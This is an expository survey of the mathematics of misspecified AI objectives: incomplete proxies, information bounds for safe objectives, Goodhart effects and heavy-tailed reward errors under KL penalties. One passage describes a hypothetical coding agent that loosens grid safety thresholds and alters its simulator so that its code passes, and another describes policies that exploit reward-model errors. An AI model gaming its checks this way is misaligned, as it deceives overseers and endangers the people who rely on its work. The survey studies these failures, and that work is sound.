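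If the condition holds, every incomplete proxy of the kind in Theorem 1 is dangerous. For any omitted attribute and any level of utility, however low, there is a floor for that attribute low enough that fully optimizing the proxy will bring utility to that level or below.

The proof extends the earlier swap. A state is decent if it is possible and its utility is at least $u$. Because the decent states fit in a finite box, one of them has the highest proxy score among them. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state frees room to raise a measured one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the proxy score goes up, so the new state cannot be decent. A robot that keeps approaching the highest possible proxy score must therefore eventually pass the best decent score. If its score converges to that maximum, it eventually stays above the best decent score, and every state from then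 on has a utility below $u$.

A case with two attributes shows how bad this can get. Let

$$U = (1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y}), \qquad x + y \le 0,$$

and let the proxy be $x$. Each attribute can add at most 1 to utility however large it becomes, but it can subtract any amount as it becomes more negative. If the robot trades $y$ for $x$ one for one, utility changes as follows, with the simpler utility function $U = x + y$ alongside for comparison:

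| $x$ | $y$ | Utility with diminishing value | Utility $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 | 0 |

Between the third row and the fourth, people gain about 0.04 from the extra $x$ and lose about 128 from the missing $y$. The proxy still improves by 2, because it doesn't reflect that additional $x$ now barely matters to people and that $y$ now matters enormously.

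Under $U = x + y$, the robot pushes the omitted attribute $y$ just as far, but utility doesn't fall because one unit of $x$ fully compensates for one unit of $y$. The condition of Theorem 2 fails here because the possible states with a utility of at least 0 form the line $x + y = 0$, which extends forever in both directions.

A proxy can still be unsafe when the condition fails. If the utility function is instead $U = x + 2y$, maximizing $x$ lowers utility by one for every unit traded, without limit, whereas maximizing $y$ raises utility without limit. Failure of the condition means only that some incomplete proxy does not lead to the guaranteed loss, and the designer may not have chosen that one.

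The loss is "without limit" only in the sense that the theorem lets the floor be as low as any given loss requires. If the floors are fixed, there is a worst case, because $U$ increases in every attribute and so no state can be worse than the one with every attribute at its floor. In the first example, if $y$ cannot go below $-3$, the loss stops at 18.1. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier supplement to the same paper, included the low floor in the formal statement of the theorem but singled out compactness as the key criterion when explaining it. The published version lists the floor as a separate criterion.

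### Diminishing returns

It would be hard to check directly whether the set of decent states fits in a finite box. Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to recognize. It uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the ratio

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

An attribute's sensitivity is the utility that a little more of it would add, divided by the amount of the shared resource that the increase would use. It is therefore the value people get from the next bit of the resource spent on that attribute.

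In the recommender example, moving a little attention from diversity to revenue raises the proxy at every stage, but its effect on people depends on the sensitivity of each attribute, which is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start the sensitivity is $1/2$ for revenue and $1/14$ for diversity, so people gain seven times as much as they lose. When every attribute is at 5, the sensitivities are equal and the trade no longer helps. When revenue reaches 7 and diversity has fallen to 1, people lose seven times as much as they gain from each transfer.

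Under Proposition 1, the compactness condition holds if $U$ and $C$ are each a sum of separate functions of the individual attributes, sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of the resource. Moving far in one direction then means raising some attributes and lowering others, since raising all of them would break the constraint. Eventually the rising attributes add less to $U$ per unit of resource than the falling ones take away. From then on, each further unit of movement lowers $U$ by at least a fixed amount, so the total loss grows without limit.

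These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that two goods share a budget of 2 units and that people value each good by the natural logarithm of its amount. With one unit of each, utility is $\ln 1 + \ln 1 = 0$. If the proxy counts only the first good, the optimizer shifts the budget from the second good to the first. With 1.9 units of the first and 0.1 of the second, utility is $-1.7$. With 1.99 and 0.01 it is $-3.9$, and with 1.9999 and 0.0001 it is $-8.5$. Utility falls without limit as the amount of the second good approaches zero, even though that amount cannot be negative.

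To fit this case into the model, one has to treat the logarithms as the attributes, and logarithms have no floor. The case then breaks the last condition of Proposition 1, because doubling a minute amount uses up hardly any of the budget, but it still meets the compactness condition. This matters for judging whether real floors are low. Many things people value come in amounts that cannot fall below zero, but whether that limit offers real protection depends on how much people value the last of each thing. For example, the last litre of drinking water is worth far more than the last television channel.

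### Undervaluing an attribute instead of omitting it

A designer who knows that an attribute matters, but not how much, might include it with a guessed weight. In the two-good example, such a proxy is the logarithm of the first good plus $w$ times the logarithm of the second. People value the goods equally, so the correct weight is 1. With $w = 0.1$, the optimizer keeps about 0.18 units of the second good and utility ends at $-1.1$. With $w = 0.01$, a hundredfold error, utility ends at $-3.2$. With $w = 0$, which omits the second good altogether, the loss has no limit.

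A positive weight protects the second good only if the proxy also has the right shape. The logarithm rises so steeply near zero that taking the last of the second good would lower the proxy by more than the extra first good could raise it. If the proxy instead counted plain units, as in $a + 0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of the first and second goods, each unit moved from the second good to the first would raise the proxy by 0.9. The optimizer would then move every unit, as it would if the designer had left the second good out.

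Small mistakes other than omission can also have large consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, and a terminal goal, which people want for its own sake. The terminal goal carries a large reward $M$. After collecting it, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of $M/20$.

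An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects $M/20$ at every step. If the ordinary state gives little reward and each trip to the terminal goal takes $T$ steps, an agent that pursues the terminal goal averages about $M/T$ per step, which is less than $M/20$ once $T$ exceeds 20. An agent that maximizes the proxy then stays at the instrumental goal permanently. This proxy omits nothing, and the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. The damage occurs because the agent can collect this small reward repeatedly. Setting one reward too high can therefore cause, through a different mechanism, the sort of harm that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell traced to a missing reward.

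### Objections to the model

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, disagreed about how much Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper had shown. One complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a hurried reader might think more was happening than really was. To make the point, the reviewer restated the theorems in ordinary language. Theorem 2 became, roughly, that going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing that harm.

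This point has some merit. The compactness condition must hold at every level of utility, however low, which is possible only if utility has no lower bound. If there is a worst possible outcome, such as everyone's death, the condition fails and no optimizer can cause unlimited loss.

A weaker result still holds because the proof handles one level of utility at a time. It works for any level where the states with at least that much utility fit in a finite box. If people pick a threshold for catastrophe and this condition holds there, full optimization pushes utility below the threshold, provided the floor is low enough. This weaker result may be enough for practical purposes.

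The same reviewer called the separability assumption in Proposition 1 "incredibly strong". It requires each attribute to contribute to utility independently of the others, but a video's accuracy, for instance, is worth little if nobody watches it. The reviewer would have preferred a simpler paper with a linear utility function, a convex constraint (the possible states form a region without dents) and pictures. The recommender example has this simpler form. The reviewer still raised the score to 7 after the rebuttal.

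Under the conditions of Theorem 2, every objective that covers only some attributes does harm, so a designer cannot prevent this by choosing the measured attributes more cleverly. Another reviewer thought it obvious that users could lose a lot under such an objective, since examples are easy to construct, but an example shows only that some incomplete proxy does harm.

Another reviewer disagreed with the whole set-up because it seemed to assume an AI that could carry out arbitrary tasks, whereas engineers build systems for limited tasks and test each objective before relying on it. That described AI better in 2020 than it does now, when general-purpose systems do work nobody specifically designed them for. The theorems also don't require generality. A recommender that can only reorder videos still divides a fixed amount of attention between revenue and diversity. However, a narrow system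 will often face higher floors because it can affect less. The reviewer also doubted that a fixed list of numbers can represent human preferences. This objection is harder to answer, and nothing in the model resolves it.

The assumption that attributes compete also holds less well in practice than in the model. An optimizer that runs a dairy farm to maximize litres of milk will keep the cows fairly healthy even if its objective omits their health, because sick cows give less milk. It will keep them only as healthy as milk production requires, but lowering their health below that point wouldn't produce more milk, so the swap behind Theorem 1 no longer works. Similarly, a recommender that ruins its community may lose the viewers who bring in the revenue. Omitted attributes are most at risk when the measured ones don't depend on them.

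These qualifications bear on how strongly one should state Russell's claim. In 2014 he wrote that unconstrained variables "often" go to extremes and that the result "may" be undesirable, which the model supports fairly well. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, went further and wrote that "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine together with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. That does not follow from Theorems 1 and 2. Catastrophe also requires competition between the attributes, floors low enough to be catastrophic, and a fixed proxy that the machine goes on optimizing. (The same paper proves that protecting the omitted attributes or revising the proxy can prevent the loss, under strong assumptions of their own.)

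### Time is not capability

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the consequences of misspecified rewards increase as AI systems become more capable. But their theorems describe a single robot, with one set of possible states, approaching the highest proxy score over time $t$, rather than comparing a weak robot with a strong one. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to rising optimization pressure than to rising capability.

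The results don't predict a sudden fall in utility, because the model allows any continuous path and doesn't specify how fast the robot moves along it. In the recommender example, utility drops steeply relative to the proxy near the end, but the robot could take a week or a century to cover that last stretch.

The effect of greater capability depends on what a more capable robot does differently. If it only works faster, it follows the same path and reaches the bad states sooner, which gives people less time to notice. If a weak robot stalls partway, say at a proxy score of 10 in the recommender example, people are best off with the weak one. A robot is also more dangerous if it can push an omitted attribute further down. In the two-attribute example, a robot that can lower $y$ only to $-3$ leaves people 18.1 worse off, while one that can reach $-5$ leaves them 146.4 worse off.

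Capability might also mean doing more with the same resources. Suppose a better recommender uses attention so efficiently that the squares can sum to 400 instead of 100. Optimizing the same two-attribute proxy still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but utility now ends at 28.3, well above the 16 that people had at the start.

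## How capable must an optimizer be before a fixed objective becomes catastrophic?

Marklund and colleagues hold the objective fixed and compare how people fare under a weak agent, which knows nothing about its environment, and a strong one, which knows everything that matters.

Their results concern *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. A reward for curing cancer is one example. A *deontological* objective scores the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a system to imitate what people do. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a result without knowing how to achieve it, but this also means the agent may achieve it in a way the designer never considered.

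### Ignorance, knowledge and catastrophe

In the model, the environment $\rho^*$ gives the probability $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ of each outcome $o$ under each policy $\pi$. The designer's true reward is $r^*(o)$, and the proxy reward is $\hat r(o)$. Capability here means knowing what each policy would lead to, so a very capable agent knows $\rho^*$ when it maximizes expected proxy reward.

An *uninformed* policy, at the other extreme, contains no information about the environment or the true reward. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by a randomly initialized neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best expected true reward from any uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, $V_0$, and think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an AI.

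Now suppose the robot is superintelligent, but its objective is a random network that turns camera images into scores. It would do all it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look like nothing anyone knows. The *primordial value*, $\overline V$, is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes an objective that contains no information about what people want. (Strictly, it is the value for the best such objective.)

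Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from $V_0$ down to $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$, where $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. The best uninformed policy is therefore safe by definition. It is also assumed to do much better than a capable agent with a random objective. This assumption depends on the environment, and is more plausible for a robot on an empty floor than for one beside the switches of a chemical plant.

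### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the number of bits of information about $r^*$ that a safe proxy must contain. If a designer describes their preferences in a $k$-bit message and the agent builds its objective from that message, the objective contains at most $k$ bits about those preferences.

The minimum depends on how *attainable* outcomes are. For each possible environment, take the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, then average over environments. Let $p$ be this average for the most attainable outcome. If the capable agent's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

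$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the information in the proxy. On the right, $\text{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and the KL divergence measures how different the two coins are.

The theorem has three important conditions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
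- Which outcomes are attainable has nothing to do with which ones people like.
- The designer fixes the proxy using only their preferences, without further information about the environment.

Marklund and colleagues work through a special case that shows why the result holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one outcome in a thousand is safe (true reward 1) and the rest are unsafe (true reward 0). The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes exactly one group attainable. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which group that will be, and the agent then picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

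For the agent to do well on average, the designer must have put a safe outcome at the top of a large share of the groups. With no information, the top outcome in a group is safe with probability 0.001. Raising this to one half takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4 \text{ bits}.$$

The groups are independent, so information about one is no help with another, and the designer needs at least 4 million bits in total. The same formula gives the best that any proxy of a given size could achieve:

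| Information in the proxy | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 million bits | 17% |
| 4 million bits | 50% |
| 8.5 million bits | 90% |

Suppose also that nine policies in ten are safe. An agent that picks a policy at random then does as well as a fully capable agent could with 8.5 million bits of guidance. Most policies can be safe even though most outcomes are not, because many policies can lead to the same outcome. Most ways of moving a robot's joints, for example, end with it on the floor. A random agent usually picks a safe policy, but a capable agent searches the attainable outcomes for whatever its proxy scores highest, so the large share of safe policies doesn't make it safe.

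Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to write a change that anybody accepted. But a highly capable agent whose objective rewards few outages and good simulator results may loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages would fall for a while, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

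They estimate that a safe objective for such an agent would need millions or billions of terabytes, because one outcome is a whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. The theorem alone doesn't support this estimate, because the bits required per group depend on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits can single out a safe one, however long the record. The requirement reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. Hardly any random string of letters is a readable book, and the share shrinks as the book gets longer. Safe outcomes may be rare in the same way, but that is a further claim about what people value.

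### Do the results cover today's training?

Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The theorem does hold regardless of where an objective came from. Engineers may write it by hand, learn it from human ratings or derive it from a written list of principles, but in each case it contains a limited amount of information about what people want.

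A limited amount of information about people's preferences may still be enough, though. The claim depends mainly on the condition that rewards are independent across outcomes, and this condition is what makes the requirement so large. In practice, one fact about people's preferences applies to many outcomes. For example, an agent that has learned people hate blackouts can apply this to every possible future of the power grid.

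Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and prove a second version of the theorem. They divide outcomes into cells in which all outcomes have the same true reward, while different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ now refers to the most attainable cell. They argue that this hardly helps, because if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, a cell is about as hard to reach as any single outcome in it.

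That argument is plausible for narrow cells but fails for broad ones. "The lights stay on and nobody has tampered with the simulator" describes a vast number of possible futures, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. That cell's attainability is close to 1, so with the example's other numbers unchanged, the minimum drops from 4 million bits to 4 bits. Four bits might still not be enough, since the theorem gives only a minimum, but a minimum that low doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. The disagreement is about whether human preferences divide the future into a few broad categories or a huge number of narrow ones. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work.

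Two other features of industrial training fit the model poorly. Companies often revise an objective after they see how a system exploits it, so the later objective reflects something about the environment, but the theorem covers only objectives that the designer fixes in advance. Developers also usually stop training early and freeze the system's parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective once in use. It might still behave as if it did, but they have not established when that would happen.

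### What should count as catastrophic?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revise their earlier account of catastrophe. They object to the two reference points that theorists normally use, the best and worst possible outcomes. Falling short of the best outcome need not harm anyone. The worst outcome is what a malicious agent would aim for, whereas the usual worry about misspecified objectives is that an agent does great damage as a side effect.

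The new definition starts from the *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$, which is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below this is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. To measure how bad a loss is, they add the *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the simplest probability distribution over histories that is independent of $r^*$, where simplicity means having the shortest computer program. Performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

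$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

An agent that leaves things as they would have been without it scores $\eta = 0$, and one that wipes out every benefit of past and future human effort scores $\eta = 1$. In a small grid world where people have been moving towards a favoured square, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit.

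They give a more intuitive example from the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks or only air. Either would destroy the city, which they consider a catastrophe. But a program that short couldn't produce the player's worst nightmare, in their example a city where every building looks like a giant spider, because it is too short to describe what people love or detest.

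In this paper, Marklund and colleagues call the approach they used in an early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* "problematic". That approach defined catastrophe by what a supremely competent agent with an unrelated goal would do, which is itself a difficult question about the environment. The new definition avoids this, but the theorem about bits still uses the old reference point. Restating the theorem for the new definition would require showing that a capable agent with an uninformed objective pushes value down to about $V^{\perp}$.

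The new paper also gives a reason to doubt the theorem's condition that what an agent can attain is independent of what people like. It observes that the state of the world carries information about human preferences, partly because people have shaped the world and partly because evolution adapted people to it. For example, humans want oxygen, and the air contains it.

### Limiting the optimizer by the right amount

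Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. The agent starts from a uniform mixture $P_0$ of the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those with higher expected proxy reward $\hat f(\pi)$:

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ it stays with the starting mixture, and as $\lambda$ rises it concentrates on the highest-scoring policies. As before, $\lambda$ sets optimization pressure, not capability. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then no matter how few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive $\lambda$, beats the contemporary value.

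The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. Shrinking the reward far enough reduces the information in the proxy below any chosen limit. The noise averages out, so as $\lambda$ rises from zero, expected true value initially changes at a rate equal to the shrinking factor multiplied by the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so the first small increase in $\lambda$ raises expected true value.

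An invented case with 1,000 policies shows both the gain and the danger of optimizing a proxy. In 499 of them, the true value is 0.5 and the proxy score is 0. In another 500, the true value is 0.8 and the proxy score is 1. The last policy is a disaster, with a true value of 0 but a proxy score of 2.

| $\lambda$ | Expected true value | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.4% |
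| 2.5 | 0.76 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.44 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

The proxy ranks 999 of the 1,000 policies correctly, and at first this outweighs the single mistake, so true value rises. It then falls, as in the second of the four claims, although it cannot go below zero. The theorem guarantees only the initial rise. It doesn't determine the size of the gain or the best $\lambda$, and a designer who cannot measure true value will not know when it has peaked.

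### An objective that mentions everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use the same exponential formula as one example of an optimizer. Their results cover any optimizer that, as its power grows without limit, puts almost all its probability on states that score near the maximum. They ask whether a dangerous objective could pass a test of how closely it resembles human values.

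The simplest test allows the agent's valuation to differ from the human one on at most a certain fraction of the possible states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough for the worst outcome. For example, an agent that controls two railway switches has four possible states to choose from. It values three exactly as people do but gives the fourth, a train crash, the top score. A weak optimizer might seldom cause the crash, but an unlimited one always will.

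Perfect states offer some protection. Scores cannot exceed 1, so an objective that scores a terrible state above all others must give less than 1 to every state that people consider perfect. If 99 of 1,000 states are perfect, the objective must score at least 100 states wrongly (those 99 and the terrible one), and a test that allows fewer errors will exclude it.

Cross and colleagues also change the attribute model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy leaves out some attributes that people value, whereas Cross and colleagues' proxy increases with all of them but may trade them off at different rates than people would. When the possible states are bounded, such a proxy can lead an unlimited optimizer to the worst state on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling.

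In the earlier recommender example, the squares of four attributes can sum to at most 100, and none can be negative. Consider the proxy

$$s_A + \frac{s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2}{100}.$$

The proxy rewards more of all four attributes, but its maximum is at $(10, 0, 0, 0)$, with everything devoted to advertising revenue. Utility there is 10, down from 16 at the start. Diversity and well-being fall to zero even though the proxy includes them, because it gives almost no reward for the first small amount of each. The result shows that such objectives exist, but not how often training would produce one.

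### More strategies to choose from

None of these theorems identifies the level of capability at which trouble begins. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem compares two extremes, and Cross and colleagues consider the limit. A statistical argument about the number of available strategies comes closer to an answer.

In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) consider an AI that picks whichever commercial strategy appears to have the highest risk-adjusted return, for instance when setting insurance prices for individual customers. They count some strategies as unethical, meaning that the AI's owner risks fines, compensation claims or boycotts if people find out. The AI's estimate of the return leaves out this cost. If unethical strategies are otherwise no worse than ethical ones, they will look better on average by the amount of the missing cost, and their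 apparent returns will also vary more if the cost varies.

If a share $q$ of the strategies is unethical and the AI picks an unethical one with probability $p_U$, then Beale and colleagues define the *unethical odds ratio* as

$$\Upsilon = \frac{p_U}{1-p_U} \div \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the AI is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than someone who picks at random. With a ratio of 10, if 5% of the strategies are unethical, the AI has a 35% chance of choosing one.

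One simulation modeled choices among 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. Returns followed a normal distribution in some runs and a Student t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom in others. The t distribution has fatter tails, so extreme returns are more common.

| Apparent advantage of unethical strategies | Chosen, normal returns | Chosen, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
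| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Spread wider by 20% | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

As the number of strategies grows, the one with the highest return tends to come from further out in the tail. If returns are normally distributed and unethical strategies return half a standard deviation more on average, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.4 among strategies with returns two standard deviations above the ethical average. The factor is 6.5 at four standard deviations and about 18 at six. It keeps growing without limit, so the probability that the optimizer chooses an unethical strategy approaches 1.

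The probability can rise very slowly as the number of strategies grows. Under the assumptions in the second row of the table, a rough calculation suggests that it reaches 50% at around 200,000 strategies but 90% only at something like $10^{18}$. If unethical returns also have a wider spread, 10,000 strategies are nearly enough to reach 90%.

With a Pareto distribution, whose tail is fat, the odds ratio levels off. The share of returns above a high level $x$ is $x^{-\nu}$, so stretching the unethical returns by a factor of $1+\gamma$ multiplies their number above any such level by $(1+\gamma)^\nu$, however far out one looks. For $\nu = 7$, a 5% stretch gives a limiting odds ratio of about 1.4, and a 50% stretch gives about 17. If a tenth of the strategies are unethical, the chance of choosing one settles at about 13.5% in the first case and 65.5% in the second. Fat tails are reassuring only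 in this comparison, where both kinds of strategy have them. If the unethical returns alone have the fatter tail, they win almost every time once the set is large enough. (Heavy tails in a proxy's error are dangerous for a different reason.)

The calculation treats the strategies as independent, but a million prices that differ by a penny are not a million separate chances to find an extreme return. Beale and colleagues therefore suggest estimating an effective number of independent strategies, which may be much smaller than the total number.

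The principle also concerns how often an AI chooses an unethical strategy, not how much harm follows. A strategy that earns $10 million and later brings a $1 million fine counts as unethical, but it leaves its owner better off than an honest strategy that earns $5 million. In this case, the larger set of strategies has helped by the owner's true objective. It may have harmed customers, but the model doesn't measure that.

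## Why can selecting harder on a useful proxy lower true value?

Beale and colleagues' AI chooses badly because its estimates leave out a cost that unethical strategies share. Selection can also mislead when a proxy is unbiased and its errors are random. Suppose a recommender's designers score each video with a small viewer survey. The top-scoring video is probably good, but its surveyed viewers probably also liked it more than most viewers would, since both raise a video's score.

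Write the proxy score as $P = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an error independent of it. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P = p] = p \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}.$$

The expected true value is the proxy score multiplied by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true value. If true value and noise have equal variances, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true value of 2. If the noise has a variance of 3 and true value has a variance of 1, the same score predicts a true value of 1.

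Best-of-n shows what happens as selection gets stronger. These are average results when true value has a variance of 1:

| Samples | Proxy score, noise variance 1 | True value | Proxy score, noise variance 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

In both cases, the noise widens the gap between proxy and true value, but true value still rises. This kind of noise therefore cannot explain why true value would ever fall.

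Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term *regressional* for this effect, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. They consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and suggests an easy remedy, "just use Bayes". In the earlier example, that means multiplying each score by one half or one quarter. This corrects the forecast, but shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

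With normal noise, a proxy also remains useful for telling the best options apart until selection is very strict. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between proxy and true value among the top-scoring options. If the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of true value, the paper's rough rule implies that a designer can ignore the problem unless they select more strictly than about one option in $5 \times 10^{21}$.

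### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

Manheim and Garrabrant's second category, the *extremal* effect, can lower true value. Here selection reaches options unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy, and the old relationship no longer holds. (Their other two categories involve interventions that break the causal link between proxy and goal, and other agents who exploit the proxy.)

Selecting harder on a useful proxy can lower true value in more than one way. One is that the proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough only over the range people had observed. Suppose a gardener has tried up to one unit of fertilizer and found that the benefit to the crop roughly equals the amount. The true benefit of $x$ units is $x - 0.05x^2$, which is 0.95 at one unit, so the gardener's rule is nearly right there. But the true benefit peaks at 5 with 10 units and falls to zero at 20.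 At 30 units, the crop is worse off by 15 than with no fertilizer.

In the second case, the relationship between the proxy and the true value changes at some boundary. For example, an anemometer may under-read once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so measured wind relates to storm damage differently above that speed.

According to *Embedded Agency*, the extremal effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The change is sharp for the anemometer but gradual for the fertilizer. Both problems are hard to anticipate mainly because data from the ordinary range contain little trace of them.

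### When the largest errors win

True value can also fall back even if the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same, provided very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal distributions are *light-tailed*: fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. Under a power law with $\Pr(X > x) = x^{-3}$, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

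Suppose half of all videos have a true value of 1 and the other half −1. The recommender keeps only videos whose proxy score exceeds some minimum. The table gives the average true value of the videos it keeps when the error is standard normal, exponential with $\Pr(X > x) = e^{-(x-1)}$, or follows the power law. The exponential and power-law distributions both start at $x = 1$.

| Minimum score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
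|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

To score above 5, a good video needs an error above 4 and a bad one needs an error above 6. Under the normal distribution, an error above 6 is about 32,000 times rarer than one above 4, so almost every video that passes is good. To score above 100, a good video needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101. Under the power law, these are almost equally rare, so the score hardly separates good videos from bad ones. The exponential case lies on the boundary between these two, where stricter selection stops helping but does no harm.

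Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. It requires three conditions:

- The error is independent of true value.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed.
- True value has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

As the minimum score rises without limit, expected true value then returns to its average before selection, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and not from a moderate error combined with a moderately high true value. If true value has no upper bound and the error is independent with a tail lighter than any exponential, expected true value instead grows without limit.

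El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when true value and the proxy's error both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide to true value among the top options. When the error has the heavier tail, a high overall correlation can be misleading. If true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, their rough rule is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 becomes counterproductive once the designer keeps less than about 14% of the options. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends on the bound, though. In one of their examples where true value also follows a power law, true value starts to decline only when the designer keeps about one option in four million.

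### Why a KL penalty may not help

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, which is trained on people's judgments. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[P] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. They hope that a policy close to the starting one cannot exploit the reward model's errors very much.

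Selecting harder on a useful proxy can lower true value when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose proxy scores have the power-law tail from the table. A policy could copy the starting policy 99% of the time and otherwise produce outputs that score above 1,000. This raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting policy. If the outputs instead score above a million, the policy needs them only once in 100,000 attempts to get the same increase, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the same method requires about 10 nats, however rare the high-scoring outputs are.

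Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the starting one can have only a slightly higher average true value. A KL penalty therefore allows a very high proxy score with almost no improvement in true value.

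The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that if developers weaken the penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for true value to rise. They expect the failure to be more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target.

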